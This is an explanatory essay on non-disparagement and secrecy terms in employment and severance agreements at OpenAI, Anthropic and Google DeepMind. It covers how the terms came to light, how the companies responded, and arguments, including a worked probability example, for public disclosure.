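# Should AI developers and AI safety organisations disclose their non-disparagement terms?

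## What non-disparagement terms are and what disclosing them could mean

A non-disparagement term is a promise in a contract not to criticise an organisation, even truthfully. Employers in many industries use such terms, often in the papers that people sign when they leave a job. The terms became a public controversy among companies that build advanced AI in 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Later there were disputes over similar terms at two other developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The controversy also involves AI safety organisations, the institutes and non-profits that study the dangers of AI or test AI systems for them. Some people want all these organisations to state publicly whether they use the terms, others think this is unnecessary or would do harm, and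 others want the terms abolished.

### The term and its neighbours

People often confuse non-disparagement terms with three other restraints. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an engineer leaves Larkfield AI, having signed this term: "The Employee will never make a statement that could harm the reputation of the Company." A year later, on Larkfield's website, she reads a safety policy that requires certain tests before any release and a report showing that the company released its newest model without them. She posts online, "Larkfield broke its own safety policy." The post is true and based on public facts, but it breaches the non-disparagement term because it could harm Larkfield's reputation.

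She has breached nothing else. A confidentiality term forbids revealing non-public information, and she revealed none. A non-compete term forbids working for a rival, usually for a limited period, and she has not taken a job anywhere. Non-compete terms are unenforceable in California and lawful in Britain if "reasonable", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Defamation law applies without a contract, but it typically covers only false statements. According to The Muse, a careers site, defamation means making up bad things about someone, while disparagement means saying bad things "even if they're true". Even if an organisation drops its non-disparagement terms, anyone who is the target of an outright lie can still turn to defamation law, as Fortune (2024) notes.

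National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* describes a Georgia court case similar to the Larkfield case. Former employees had signed a settlement that prohibited "any disparaging or defamatory remarks". They then told others, accurately, that the authorities were investigating their former employer for insurance fraud and other crimes. The Court of Appeals upheld the judgment against them. Many courts accept that a true statement can disparage, and they do so more readily when a contract uses both "disparage" and "defame", since the parties presumably meant two different things.

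Signers do not always read the promise so broadly. One former OpenAI employee, in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, recalled assuming that the agreement could not possibly cover true and reasonable criticism. The same commenter explained that a confidentiality term already covers criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, and that the non-disparagement term adds a ban on criticism based on public information. The Larkfield engineer's criticism was based on public information.

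American federal law makes a similar distinction. The *Speak Out Act* (2022), which concerns disputes over sexual assault and harassment, defines a nondisparagement clause as one that requires a party "not to make a negative statement about another party" in connection with the contract or dispute. This covers true statements as well as false ones. The Act's definition of a "nondisclosure clause" covers both information and the existence of a settlement. The question of disclosure requires separate names for these: a "confidentiality term" hides what the organisation knows or does, and a "secrecy provision" hides the agreement itself or a term in it.

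### The parts of a clause

Two people who have both signed a non-disparagement clause may be free to say very different things, depending on details such as whom the clause protects. The hospital McLaren Macomb offered a severance agreement to staff it permanently furloughed. In the wording reprinted by the legal news site JD Supra, signers promised not to make statements that could harm the image of the hospital, its parent and affiliated entities, or their officers, directors, employees, agents and representatives. Under the same wording, an AI researcher would have to keep quiet about an executive's conduct as well as the company's.

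Clauses also differ in the speech and the audience they cover. The hospital's clause covered statements to its employees or to the general public, so a complaint to one friend outside the hospital probably would not have breached it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's clause, which covered statements to "any third party", but only those made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A sample clause on Global Nerdy, a technology blog, bars the signer not only from criticising the company's services, business, integrity or veracity, but also from inducing others to do so.

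The promise can end with the job, run for a fixed number of years, or last for life. Clauses without a time limit are common, according to IRMI's glossary entry *nondisparagement clause*, and the hospital's clause applied "at all times hereafter".

Exceptions can matter as much as the promise not to disparage. The Global Nerdy sample lets the signer make truthful statements that law, regulation or legal process requires, which protects a witness who has to answer a question but not a person who volunteers a warning. An exception for all truthful statements would be far wider, and the term would then prohibit little more than defamation law already does. A safety exception falls between the two, allowing the signer to raise safety concerns but still banning other criticism. Some clauses also exempt protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation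 and from contrary contract terms. The law can protect these reports even if the clause doesn't mention them, but a signer who reads only the contract would not learn that.

Non-disparagement terms also differ in what an employer can seek after a breach. An employer that sues for damages has to prove its loss, which can be hard because the harm from a critical remark is often speculative, according to National Law Review. Some contracts therefore fix a sum in advance, though a court may refuse to enforce it if it looks like a penalty. OpenAI's agreement set no limit and made the signer liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. An employer can also seek an injunction, a court order to stop speaking. McLaren Macomb's agreement provided for one, according to the court opinion in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*.

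A mutual term binds the organisation as well. Clark Hill, a law firm, reproduces one from an assistant prosecutor's resignation agreement. He promised not to disparage his employer, and the employer promised that its officials, managers, agents and employees would not disparage him. Such a promise is risky for a large organisation, because any employee who speaks ill of the leaver may put it in breach, even one who has never heard of the agreement. Employers therefore often limit their side to named managers, or drop the clause for both sides when a leaver asks for it to be mutual. Employers can be sued over these clauses. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington revived a former employee's lawsuit over an alleged breach of a mutual clause, as the law firm Pillsbury reports. She had also sued for defamation, which is a separate claim from breach of contract.

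Finally, a secrecy provision may cover the whole agreement. Staff at the hospital McLaren Macomb could reveal their agreement's terms only to a spouse, to legal or tax advisers, or under legal compulsion. OpenAI's signers promised to keep the terms and the settlement amount "completely confidential" forever. Neither agreement expressly forbids signers to say that it exists. But the non-disparagement clause is one of the confidential terms, so a signer who keeps the promise cannot explain why she declines to criticise. The US National Labor Relations Board read the hospital's provision in much the same way, as barring employees from revealing even that the agreement contained an unlawful clause.

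### Where people sign, and what they get

Some people sign non-disparagement terms when they are hired. The Muse describes this as not uncommon, often alongside a non-compete term or a promise not to recruit former colleagues. The signer gets the job in return, and the clause is one paragraph in a long contract. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, staff at Google DeepMind in London found lifetime non-disparagement clauses in their employment contracts in 2026. They went looking only after a former colleague had spoken to the BBC about hers.

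Others are given the term in a separation agreement when they leave. The employer usually offers severance pay, which is money beyond the wages they have already earned, if they give up legal claims and make some further promises. McLaren Macomb, for example, paid severance only to those who signed. Someone who refuses such an offer doesn't get the severance but keeps everything that was already hers.

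Vested equity changes that exchange. Technology companies, especially start-ups, often pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually. Suppose a company promises an engineer 4,800 shares over four years, at 100 a month. If she leaves after 30 months, she keeps the 3,000 shares that have vested and forfeits the other 1,800. Many companies add a "cliff", an initial period (often a year) in which nothing vests, so someone who leaves during it gets no shares. Even vested shares may be hard to turn into cash, because private companies restrict when staff can sell. One former OpenAI employee described having only intermittent chances to do so.

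Severance is a new benefit that a departing employee can decline, but if the company threatens her vested equity, she has to sign to keep pay she has already earned. At a successful AI company, that pay can run to millions of dollars. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's exit documents contained a provision about cancelling equity and said that the company had never used it.

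The remaining setting is the settlement of a dispute, such as a complaint of harassment or unfair dismissal. Settling ends the dispute for both sides. The signer also gets money, and the employer often gets silence about the claim. The columnist Parmy Olson has written about a former DeepMind employee who wants the company to stop using non-disclosure agreements for people who leave after complaining of mistreatment. Lawyers on both sides negotiate many settlements line by line, and mutual terms tend to come up at this point because the person making the claim has something to bargain with. Settlements and separation agreements can overlap. For example, the assistant prosecutor's agreement was formally for a voluntary resignation, but he signed it after unspecified "allegations" against him.

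### Five forms of disclosure

A declaration is an organisation's public statement of whether, where and in what form it uses non-disparagement terms. It is one of several kinds of disclosure, and an organisation could honestly claim to have "disclosed its terms" after doing any of the following.

An organisation could disclose its terms only to job applicants. A candidate with an offer would then know what she was about to sign and could negotiate or go elsewhere. Journalists, regulators, former staff and the public would learn nothing unless candidates told them. Even the candidate may not see every term if the organisation shows her the employment contract but not the exit papers it gives departing staff. OpenAI's non-disparagement term was in its exit papers, and many current employees did not know about it.

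If an organisation publicly answered yes or no about its current templates, everyone would know whether it asks a typical person who joins or leaves today to accept such terms. The answer would not cover people who signed earlier versions, or individually negotiated settlements, which follow no template. It would also leave out details of the clause, such as when it applies. In November 2026 Google said that it had updated its terms for new hires and removed "the post-termination aspect" of the non-disparagement clause. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* points out that the change left existing contracts as they were, and that new hires still may not disparage the company while they work there. If Google answered "no" when asked whether it imposes lifetime terms on new staff, the answer would be accurate but would leave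 out most of the people affected.

A fuller statement would also cover past agreements and give the number of people who remain under them, which outsiders cannot easily find. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated from public staff lists that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement, at a time when five had publicly reported a release. OpenAI could have replaced this estimate with a count. It would have needed to define who remains under an agreement, because a release, which bindingly frees the signer, differs from a promise not to enforce. Some of OpenAI's messages to former staff announced a release from the non-disparagement provision, while others said that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One recipient doubted the legal force of such an email, since the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties. Piper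 wrote in a comment under the same post that, in the cases she knew of, people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive a message but could get a release by asking for one. The total would therefore depend on whether people who had never asked were counted as bound. Even a careful count would leave out who the signers are and what exactly they promised.

Publishing the template text would show how long the terms last, what exceptions and remedies they include, whether they bind both sides, and whether they must be kept secret. A reader could then see, for example, that one organisation's clause lapses on departure while another's lasts for life, but not how many people signed, which of them negotiated changes, or what the organisation told those who hesitated. Even with the text, readers can disagree about what it means. *Canaries* interpreted OpenAI's ban on "interference" with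 the company's relationships as forbidding almost anything that might harm its business. Jacob Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements, argued that the ban was only meant to stop leavers from taking business relationships with them. The post reported his objection without deciding which reading was right.

In the last form of disclosure, the organisation waives the secrecy provision so that everyone who signed may say that they did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with the company was now free to say so, whatever an earlier non-disclosure term had required. He added that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, such as those from mutual agreements. An organisation can waive secrecy without releasing signers from the non-disparagement term, and vice versa. One early OpenAI employee was released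 from the non-disparagement term but then noticed that he still could not mention that it had existed. He wrote to the company for permission and spoke publicly only after getting it.

What the public learns from a waiver depends on who chooses to speak. A waiver can reveal the names of people who signed, which no form of declaration described above would do, but it doesn't show how many signed. Someone who stays silent may never have signed, may have signed and prefer privacy, or may have forgotten the clause. The *Canaries* post proposed reducing this uncertainty with canary statements, in which people who are under no such obligation say so publicly. Each statement makes the silence of the others slightly stronger evidence that they signed.

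## How the terms became public at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The public learned of these terms from individuals. At OpenAI, a researcher refused to sign and a journalist obtained the documents. An outsider made an accusation against Anthropic on a forum, and two people who had resigned from Google DeepMind talked about their contracts. Each company explained its terms only afterwards, and each changed some and kept others.

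### OpenAI, May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left the company in April 2024. He wrote on LessWrong that he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which contained a non-disparagement term. He expected this to cost him his vested equity, which he put at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Papers he had signed on joining still bound him to confidentiality, but because he had not signed the exit papers, he could say publicly what he had turned down.

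On 14 May two much better-known people announced that they were leaving: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people with him. Three days later Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the exit agreement. She wrote that it barred leavers from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose vested equity. Her account went slightly further than the wording of the secrecy provision, which did not expressly forbid signers to mention the agreement, but few people would want to risk most of their savings by testing that difference in court.

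Altman responded on X the next day. He acknowledged the provision about cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that people would keep their vested equity even if they declined to sign. He also said he "did not know this was happening" and should have known. According to Altman, the company had already been correcting its standard exit papers for about a month, and former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

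On 22 May Piper published leaked documents relevant to this statement. OpenAI staff hold their equity as units in a holding company, whose founding documents gave OpenAI broad powers to take units back from former employees or stop them from selling. Altman signed those documents in April 2023. Piper also published a termination letter under which a departing employee had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep vested units. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, and the head of its personnel department had signed the letter. In two cases Piper reviewed, departing employees had only seven days to accept the papers OpenAI sent them.

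Altman's signature shows that he approved documents containing the power to take equity back, but not that he had read those passages or knew how his staff were using them on people who were leaving. The termination letter is harder to explain as an oversight by the company as a whole, since senior executives had signed a page that stated the threat plainly. Altman's other claim, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, may well be true. But it is weak evidence of how much pressure leavers were under, because if nearly all of them signed, the company had almost nobody to punish.

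OpenAI backed down on 23 May, six days after Piper's first report. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, so the promise also covered Kokotajlo. The company also told current staff about the change, and said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers and release former employees from those they had already agreed to. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

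The release's only exception was for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg described the people covered by the release as a majority of past employees but gave no number. OpenAI had a practical reason for the exception. If it had released only the former employee from a mutual term, she could have criticised the company while it was still barred from disparaging her. However, OpenAI could have offered to cancel both promises with her consent. Former employees with mutual terms remained bound, and outsiders had no list of them.

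The argument over what the old agreements had done continued after the message. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

### Anthropic, summer 2024

In early June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Among other things, they asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. One signatory, Neel Nanda, was a Google DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic. He was still under a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic that forbade him to disclose its existence.

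The existence of Anthropic's non-disparagement terms became public because of Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation that maintains LessWrong. Around the end of June he wrote there that he was confident, from private information he could not share, that Anthropic had used agreements similar to OpenAI's. He claimed that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to disparage the company or tell anyone about the promise. He said he knew of no threat to vested equity. Readers could not check these claims because the people who could confirm them had promised not to.

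Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion. He confirmed that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had since concluded that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. That was nine days after OpenAI's message to its former staff, and one commenter asked why Anthropic had said nothing publicly until Habryka forced it to.

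McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka replied that calling them unclear looked to him like a straightforward lie, because the agreement he knew of plainly prohibited any mention of the non-disparagement term. Nanda, who had by then obtained a release, confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit" and said he could not see how anyone might misread it. He thought it possible that McCandlish hadn't known about it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming that it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Habryka asked him to state outright that such agreements had existed.

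Nanda published the wording of his agreement, which clearly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, along with the circumstances in which his work for Anthropic ended. Other Anthropic agreements may have been vaguer, in which case McCandlish's description was accurate for some signers but not for Nanda.

The non-disparagement clause was milder than OpenAI's in several ways. Neither side was to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and the promise extended to the company's directors, officers and employees. The clause also had exceptions that left Nanda, whose agreement was under British law, free to make a protected disclosure, report a crime to the police or a breach of regulations to a regulator, and take part in an investigation. But a researcher who thought Anthropic was releasing powerful models too quickly would often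 have had no crime or breach to report, and the clause would have stopped him from publicly criticising the company for it.

Nanda had signed in mid-2022, after six months at Anthropic, in return for a cash payment. The company had paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate on his behalf, which he considered unusual and to its credit. With the lawyer's help he changed some other parts of the agreement but did not contest the non-disparagement term or its secrecy. He had good legal advice and no equity to lose, but he later wrote that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely" and had not seriously considered walking away without the money.

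Once Nanda was free to criticise Anthropic, he had little to say against it. He wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety work to friends. His main worry was that it was too willing to advance the abilities of AI systems and so intensify the race between developers. Until he spoke, outsiders could not have told from his silence whether he held these views or was hiding something grave.

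Anthropic released Nanda from both the non-disparagement term and the secrecy provision after he asked. Its general offer was narrower than a release. McCandlish wrote that the company would welcome safety concerns from former employees and would not enforce the agreement against those who raised them. Nanda asked whether Anthropic intended to keep enforcing the terms against all other criticism, and why it would hold past employees to a promise it now thought wrong to ask of new ones. After his release, he noted that the position of other former employees remained unclear. McCandlish invited anyone with concerns to write to the company's personnel department.

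The commenters also tried to work out how many people had signed. Habryka at first took "by default" to mean nearly everyone who had left. Others pointed out that companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and that one person who left in mid-2023 reported never receiving such an agreement. One commenter asked whether people who resigned had also been offered severance agreements. An answer would have narrowed the range considerably. McCandlish did not give a number in his replies.

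Commenters also disagreed about how much Anthropic was to blame. One, who had his own start-up, reported that severance templates from his law firm and an investor contained both a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement confidential. On this view, Anthropic had probably used a lawyer's standard draft. Another commenter thought that this would make the matter somewhat less bad, but that it would be much worse if the leadership had asked for the terms or insisted on them when a departing employee objected. McCandlish called the terms "standard", which is consistent with Anthropic having used a standard draft but doesn't prove it.

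McCandlish pointed to an anonymous reporting line as an alternative to public criticism. Employees could use it to report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding more powerful models. An Anthropic employee explained that reports went through an outside platform, which people could still use after leaving, to the officer responsible for the policy, who was then McCandlish himself. Anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. When a commenter objected to this, the Anthropic employee agreed that it could be uncomfortable and said he would suggest adding another board member. Such a line may get a problem fixed, but the public learns about the problem through it only if the company chooses to disclose it.

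### Google DeepMind, October and November 2026

The third case, at Google DeepMind, began with a dispute over military work. Earlier in 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified settings. In May, staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called for union recognition, hoping to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using their research. Several people resigned in the autumn. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked her last day on 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). In a farewell letter on her own website, she called the job the worst working experience of her life.

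The next day she told the BBC that her contract, at least in principle, barred her for life from criticising Google. She criticised it anyway, in that interview and in another with The Intercept. She also said of the atmosphere among her former colleagues, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*.

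Also on 21 October, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, posted the clause on X. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to International Business Times UK, he wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and contained no exception for protected disclosures. As written, the clause was therefore more restrictive than the Anthropic agreement Nanda had signed two years earlier, though British law overrides such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure. Kirsch said he had made a formal protected disclosure about the matter inside Google in September and that nothing had changed.

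In Google's first public reply, quoted by Paul (2026) in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, a spokesperson described how the company reviews its public-sector contracts and said that employees had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies to protect them from retaliation. The reply did not address whether employees' own contracts prohibited public criticism. Kirsch said he had tried raising concerns internally. He wrote on X that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism.

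Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause openly and others posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel about total surveillance. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, having read one contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared consequences at work. The promise in that contract continued after employment and had no end date, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web in *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Many staff had accepted the term as a condition of getting the job, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал in *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026).

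None of these accounts mentions a secrecy provision like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff could have found the clause by reading their contracts, but people forget what they sign, or skim it when a job offer depends on signing. Waiving secrecy would have done little here, whereas a public statement from Google would have informed both staff and the public.

The company made two concessions. On Friday 30 October, before the Post's article appeared, an executive said in reply to the internal discussion that Google would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Reports differ on whom the promise covers. International Business Times UK describes it as applying to people who leave, which would include someone who resigns next year. The Ukrainian news site Главком, in *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* (2026), describes it as applying to people who have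 already left. Current employees would want to know which is right before they resigned and spoke, and an internal message that outsiders know only through press reports is a poor basis for that decision.

The second concession was to new hires, whom the clause now binds only while they work at Google. A spokesperson told the Post on 3 November that the company had made this change "recently", but gave no date. It must have come after Kirsch's 2024 agreement, but without a date it isn't certain that the October publicity caused it.

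By early November, people with existing contracts had received no amendment, and Google's statement left open whether they would, International Business Times UK reported. Current employees told the Post that Google should delete the clause from their contracts too. Google can withdraw or reinterpret an assurance more easily than it can restore a deleted clause, which would require the employee's agreement. The staff wanted legal certainty, but no court had tested the clause, according to Главком.

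### The three cases compared

The table gives the terms as published and the position after each company's response; for Google DeepMind that means early November 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place of signing** | Exit papers | Severance agreements; some employment contracts outside the US | Papers signed for employment in Britain, including a confidentiality agreement |
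| **Duration** | Life | No end date in the clause Nanda published | Life |
| **Secrecy** | Terms and settlement amount | Terms and existence, in Nanda's agreement | None reported |
| **Penalty** | Threatened loss of vested equity; damages | No threat to vested equity; those who refused went without the severance payment | None reported |
| **How it came out** | Kokotajlo's refusal, then Piper's reports and leaked documents | Habryka's claim, then McCandlish's reply and Nanda's account | Liguori's interviews and Kirsch's post, then staff checking their contracts |
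| **What the company changed** | Dropped the term from exit papers; released most former staff; promised not to cancel vested equity | Began removing the term from standard agreements; waived secrecy; promised not to enforce against safety concerns; released Nanda on request | Ended the term at departure for new hires; promised not to enforce it against former staff |
| **Who may still be bound** | Former staff with mutual terms; others who received only a promise not to enforce | Signers without an individual release, at least on matters other than safety | Staff with older contracts, during and after employment; former staff, who have only the promise; new hires while employed |

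## The case for public disclosure

Before these disputes, outsiders could not tell which former employees were free to criticise the companies. Supporters of disclosure mostly start from this problem, and not all of them think non-disparagement terms are wrong in themselves. Habryka wrote in 2023 that such a term can make sense in some circumstances, but that he saw very little excuse for combining it with a promise to keep it secret.

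The non-disparagement terms at Wave, a mobile-money company in West Africa, came up almost by accident in a LessWrong thread about how another organisation, Nonlinear, had treated its staff. Wave has ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about AI. A commenter, jefftk, mentioned that a group well regarded in the movement used non-disparagement terms. Lincoln Quirk, a co-founder of Wave, replied that the group was Wave, and that people it dismissed or laid off got severance only if they agreed not to say bad things about the company. Ruby's *Is the Wave non-disparagement thingy okay* reprints the exchange, along with a conversation in which three forum users tried to decide how bad the practice was.

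### What the silence of former staff tells outsiders

Habryka felt betrayed because he had recommended Wave as an employer and spent dozens of hours talking about it with people, and he now suspected that he thought well of it partly because it had paid people to withhold criticism. He argued that promising both not to criticise Wave and to keep the agreement secret practically forced signers to lie, since even "I cannot answer that" would reveal the agreement. One former employee replied that he would not talk about his time at Wave rather than say only nice things. That avoids lying, but someone who asks around still hears no complaints.

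A participant in Ruby's conversation compared two ways of misleading people about your height, lying about it on a dating app and stopping your doctor from publishing the measurement. Readers expect a company to praise itself and can discount the praise, but they trust former staff more, as they would the doctor.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which the LessWrong user aysja published on 30 May 2024, makes the same argument about OpenAI. The company's former staff now work throughout the technology industry, and outsiders could easily take their silence to mean they had no serious criticism.

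A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose twenty people have left Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, and an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that it is badly run. If it is, each leaver has a 10% chance of speaking out. If it isn't, the chance is 1%, since even good employers have a few unhappy leavers. Each leaver decides independently, and so far nobody has spoken.

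If all 20 are free to speak, the chance that they would all stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%, at a badly run company. At a well-run company it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines these with the starting estimate:

(0.3 × 0.12) ÷ (0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.82) ≈ 0.06

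The silence lowers the outsider's estimate from 30% to 6%. But if all 20 had signed non-disparagement terms that made each of them a tenth as likely to speak, silence would be likely no matter how Larkfield is run, and the estimate would hardly fall.

| What the outsider knows about the 20 leavers | Chance that all stay silent if Larkfield is badly run | Chance that all stay silent if it is not | Probability that it is badly run, given silence |
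|---|---|---|---|
| All are free | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| All are bound | 82% | 98% | 26% |
| All free or all bound, equally likely | 47% | 90% | 18% |

The last figure is slightly above the midpoint of the other two because silence is some evidence that the former employees are bound by non-disparagement terms. It raises that probability from 50% to about 60%.

Disclosure most helps people who have never heard of these terms. They assume that former employees are free to speak, so their estimate is 6% when it should be 26%. People who already suspect the terms exist are at 18%, so disclosure changes their estimate less. Companies that don't use the terms also benefit, because the estimate for them drops from 18% to 6% once people know. A commenter in the Nonlinear thread pointed out that if most firms use the clauses and one doesn't, and few people realise this, that firm may look worse than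 the rest because only its critics are talking.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the terms make people a tenth as likely to speak, which nobody has measured. If the terms only halve the chance, the silence of bound staff lowers the estimate to about 15%, and it matters less who has signed. The number of leavers matters too. With three instead of 20, the estimate is 24% if they are free to speak and 29% if they are bound, so outsiders would learn very little in this way from a small AI safety non-profit's declaration.

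Former staff also have other reasons to keep quiet. A commenter under Ruby's post pointed out that former Wave employees who signed probably still hold shares in the company, which gives them an interest in its reputation regardless of the agreement. Confidentiality terms also discourage people from speaking. Even if Larkfield truthfully declared that it used no non-disparagement terms, readers would be wrong to assume that its former staff could speak with complete freedom.

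To do the calculation for a real company, an outsider would need to know how many former employees are still bound. A yes or no about the current template doesn't provide this, since most of them signed older agreements. Letting signers disclose their agreements helps only if they do so. One former Wave employee had negotiated the right to mention hers, and says she would have given up the severance otherwise. She later talked to Habryka, probably about Wave among other things, and never brought the agreement up. She knew such terms were standard, and hers left her free to speak in private, so she didn't mean to hide anything by not mentioning it. A count published by the company would not depend on what each signer mentions.

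### What applicants can find out before they commit

Amy Spurling, who has worked in human resources for more than two decades, told Fortune that she had never seen a release agreement without a non-disparagement clause (*Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, 2023). Since these agreements come with severance, employees tend to first see the clause when they leave, perhaps just after losing their jobs.

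That is a bad time to negotiate. One former Wave employee found old emails in which he objected to the clause and was told to raise it with someone else. He thinks he then ran out of time and accepted the offer unchanged. The woman who got her terms changed gave much of the credit to her mother, a lawyer who had taught her to read documents before signing them, and to savings that let her risk losing the severance. A commenter in the 2024 discussion of Anthropic resolved to ask any future employer about its termination contracts before joining, while the company was still trying to recruit them.

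Employees may not learn of a non-disparagement term by reading their employment contract. According to Piper, OpenAI's joining papers did mention the "general release" that departing employees had to sign to keep their units. But a general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful new recruit could have expected nothing more. The document that departing employees received also contained the non-disparagement term and several other restrictions. When an Anthropic employee reported in 2024 finding no non-disparagement term in their contract, another commenter replied that current OpenAI staff would have found none in theirs either.

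The harm from learning about a non-disparagement term late depends on what the employer can withhold. In the Nonlinear thread, a web developer described being fired from his first job after about 11 months and offered severance if he promised not to discuss what had happened there. The company told him that the restriction was standard and not negotiable. He refused, turning down thousands of dollars. Earlier warning would have been useful to him, but he lost nothing he had already earned. An OpenAI employee who discovered the term on leaving had years of pay at stake, and might have negotiated differently or joined another company if she had known earlier.

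This argument supports disclosure only to applicants, provided that they see the exit papers as well as the employment contract. There are two reasons to make the terms public. An applicant who asks about non-disparagement terms may look like someone who already plans to criticise the company, and a published template lets her read them without asking. People also choose employers with help from friends and careers advisers, usually well before they have an offer. Habryka was giving such help when he recommended Wave. If Wave had said publicly whether it used such terms, he would have known to be careful, and he could have judged how careful to be from the full text.

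### Former staff in positions of trust

People who leave AI developers often take jobs in which others rely on their judgement of those developers. The first version of *Canaries* counted at least 12 former OpenAI employees working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. The post argued that it is hard to trust people to regulate or evaluate AI while they are legally barred from criticising a leading developer.

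One commenter worried that the clause was broad enough to cover an evaluation that found OpenAI's models worse than its competitors'. The same commenter compared an official who only owns OpenAI shares with one who has also made promises to the company in order to keep her shares. Readers of the second official's work would want to know about those promises so that they could take them into account, but she has promised not to disclose them. A grant-maker could be in a similar position if she had to decide whether to fund research critical of her former employer.

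Hilton, the former OpenAI employee, thought that *Canaries* overstated this. People in policy and evaluation already avoid publicly disparaging companies, he wrote, because they don't want to seem partisan. He thought the agreements were unlikely to have constrained their official work, and several of the jobs required them to give up their shares anyway. Another commenter replied that such a person may sometimes feel compelled to speak out, and that a personal incentive not to is then serious, especially if nobody knows about it. Hilton agreed and said he had put his original point too strongly.

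There was also disagreement about evidence. One commenter did not want to accuse anybody of a breach of trust without a specific sign of influence, such as an official who said something bland about OpenAI and later turned out to have withheld something bad only because of her non-disparagement term. The reply was that outsiders could hardly ever find such evidence, because a person keeping the promise looks just like a person with no complaints. Both points seem right. The lack of evidence is a good reason both to avoid accusing individuals and to ask for disclosure in advance. Similarly, officials in many countries declare their shareholdings without anyone first having to prove that the shares changed a decision.

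Without disclosure, people have to guess who is bound by non-disparagement terms, and they are sometimes wrong. *Canaries* named several people in leading positions who might be bound, then removed four of them. Three, including the research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, reported that they had never signed. The fourth, head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI had recently released her.

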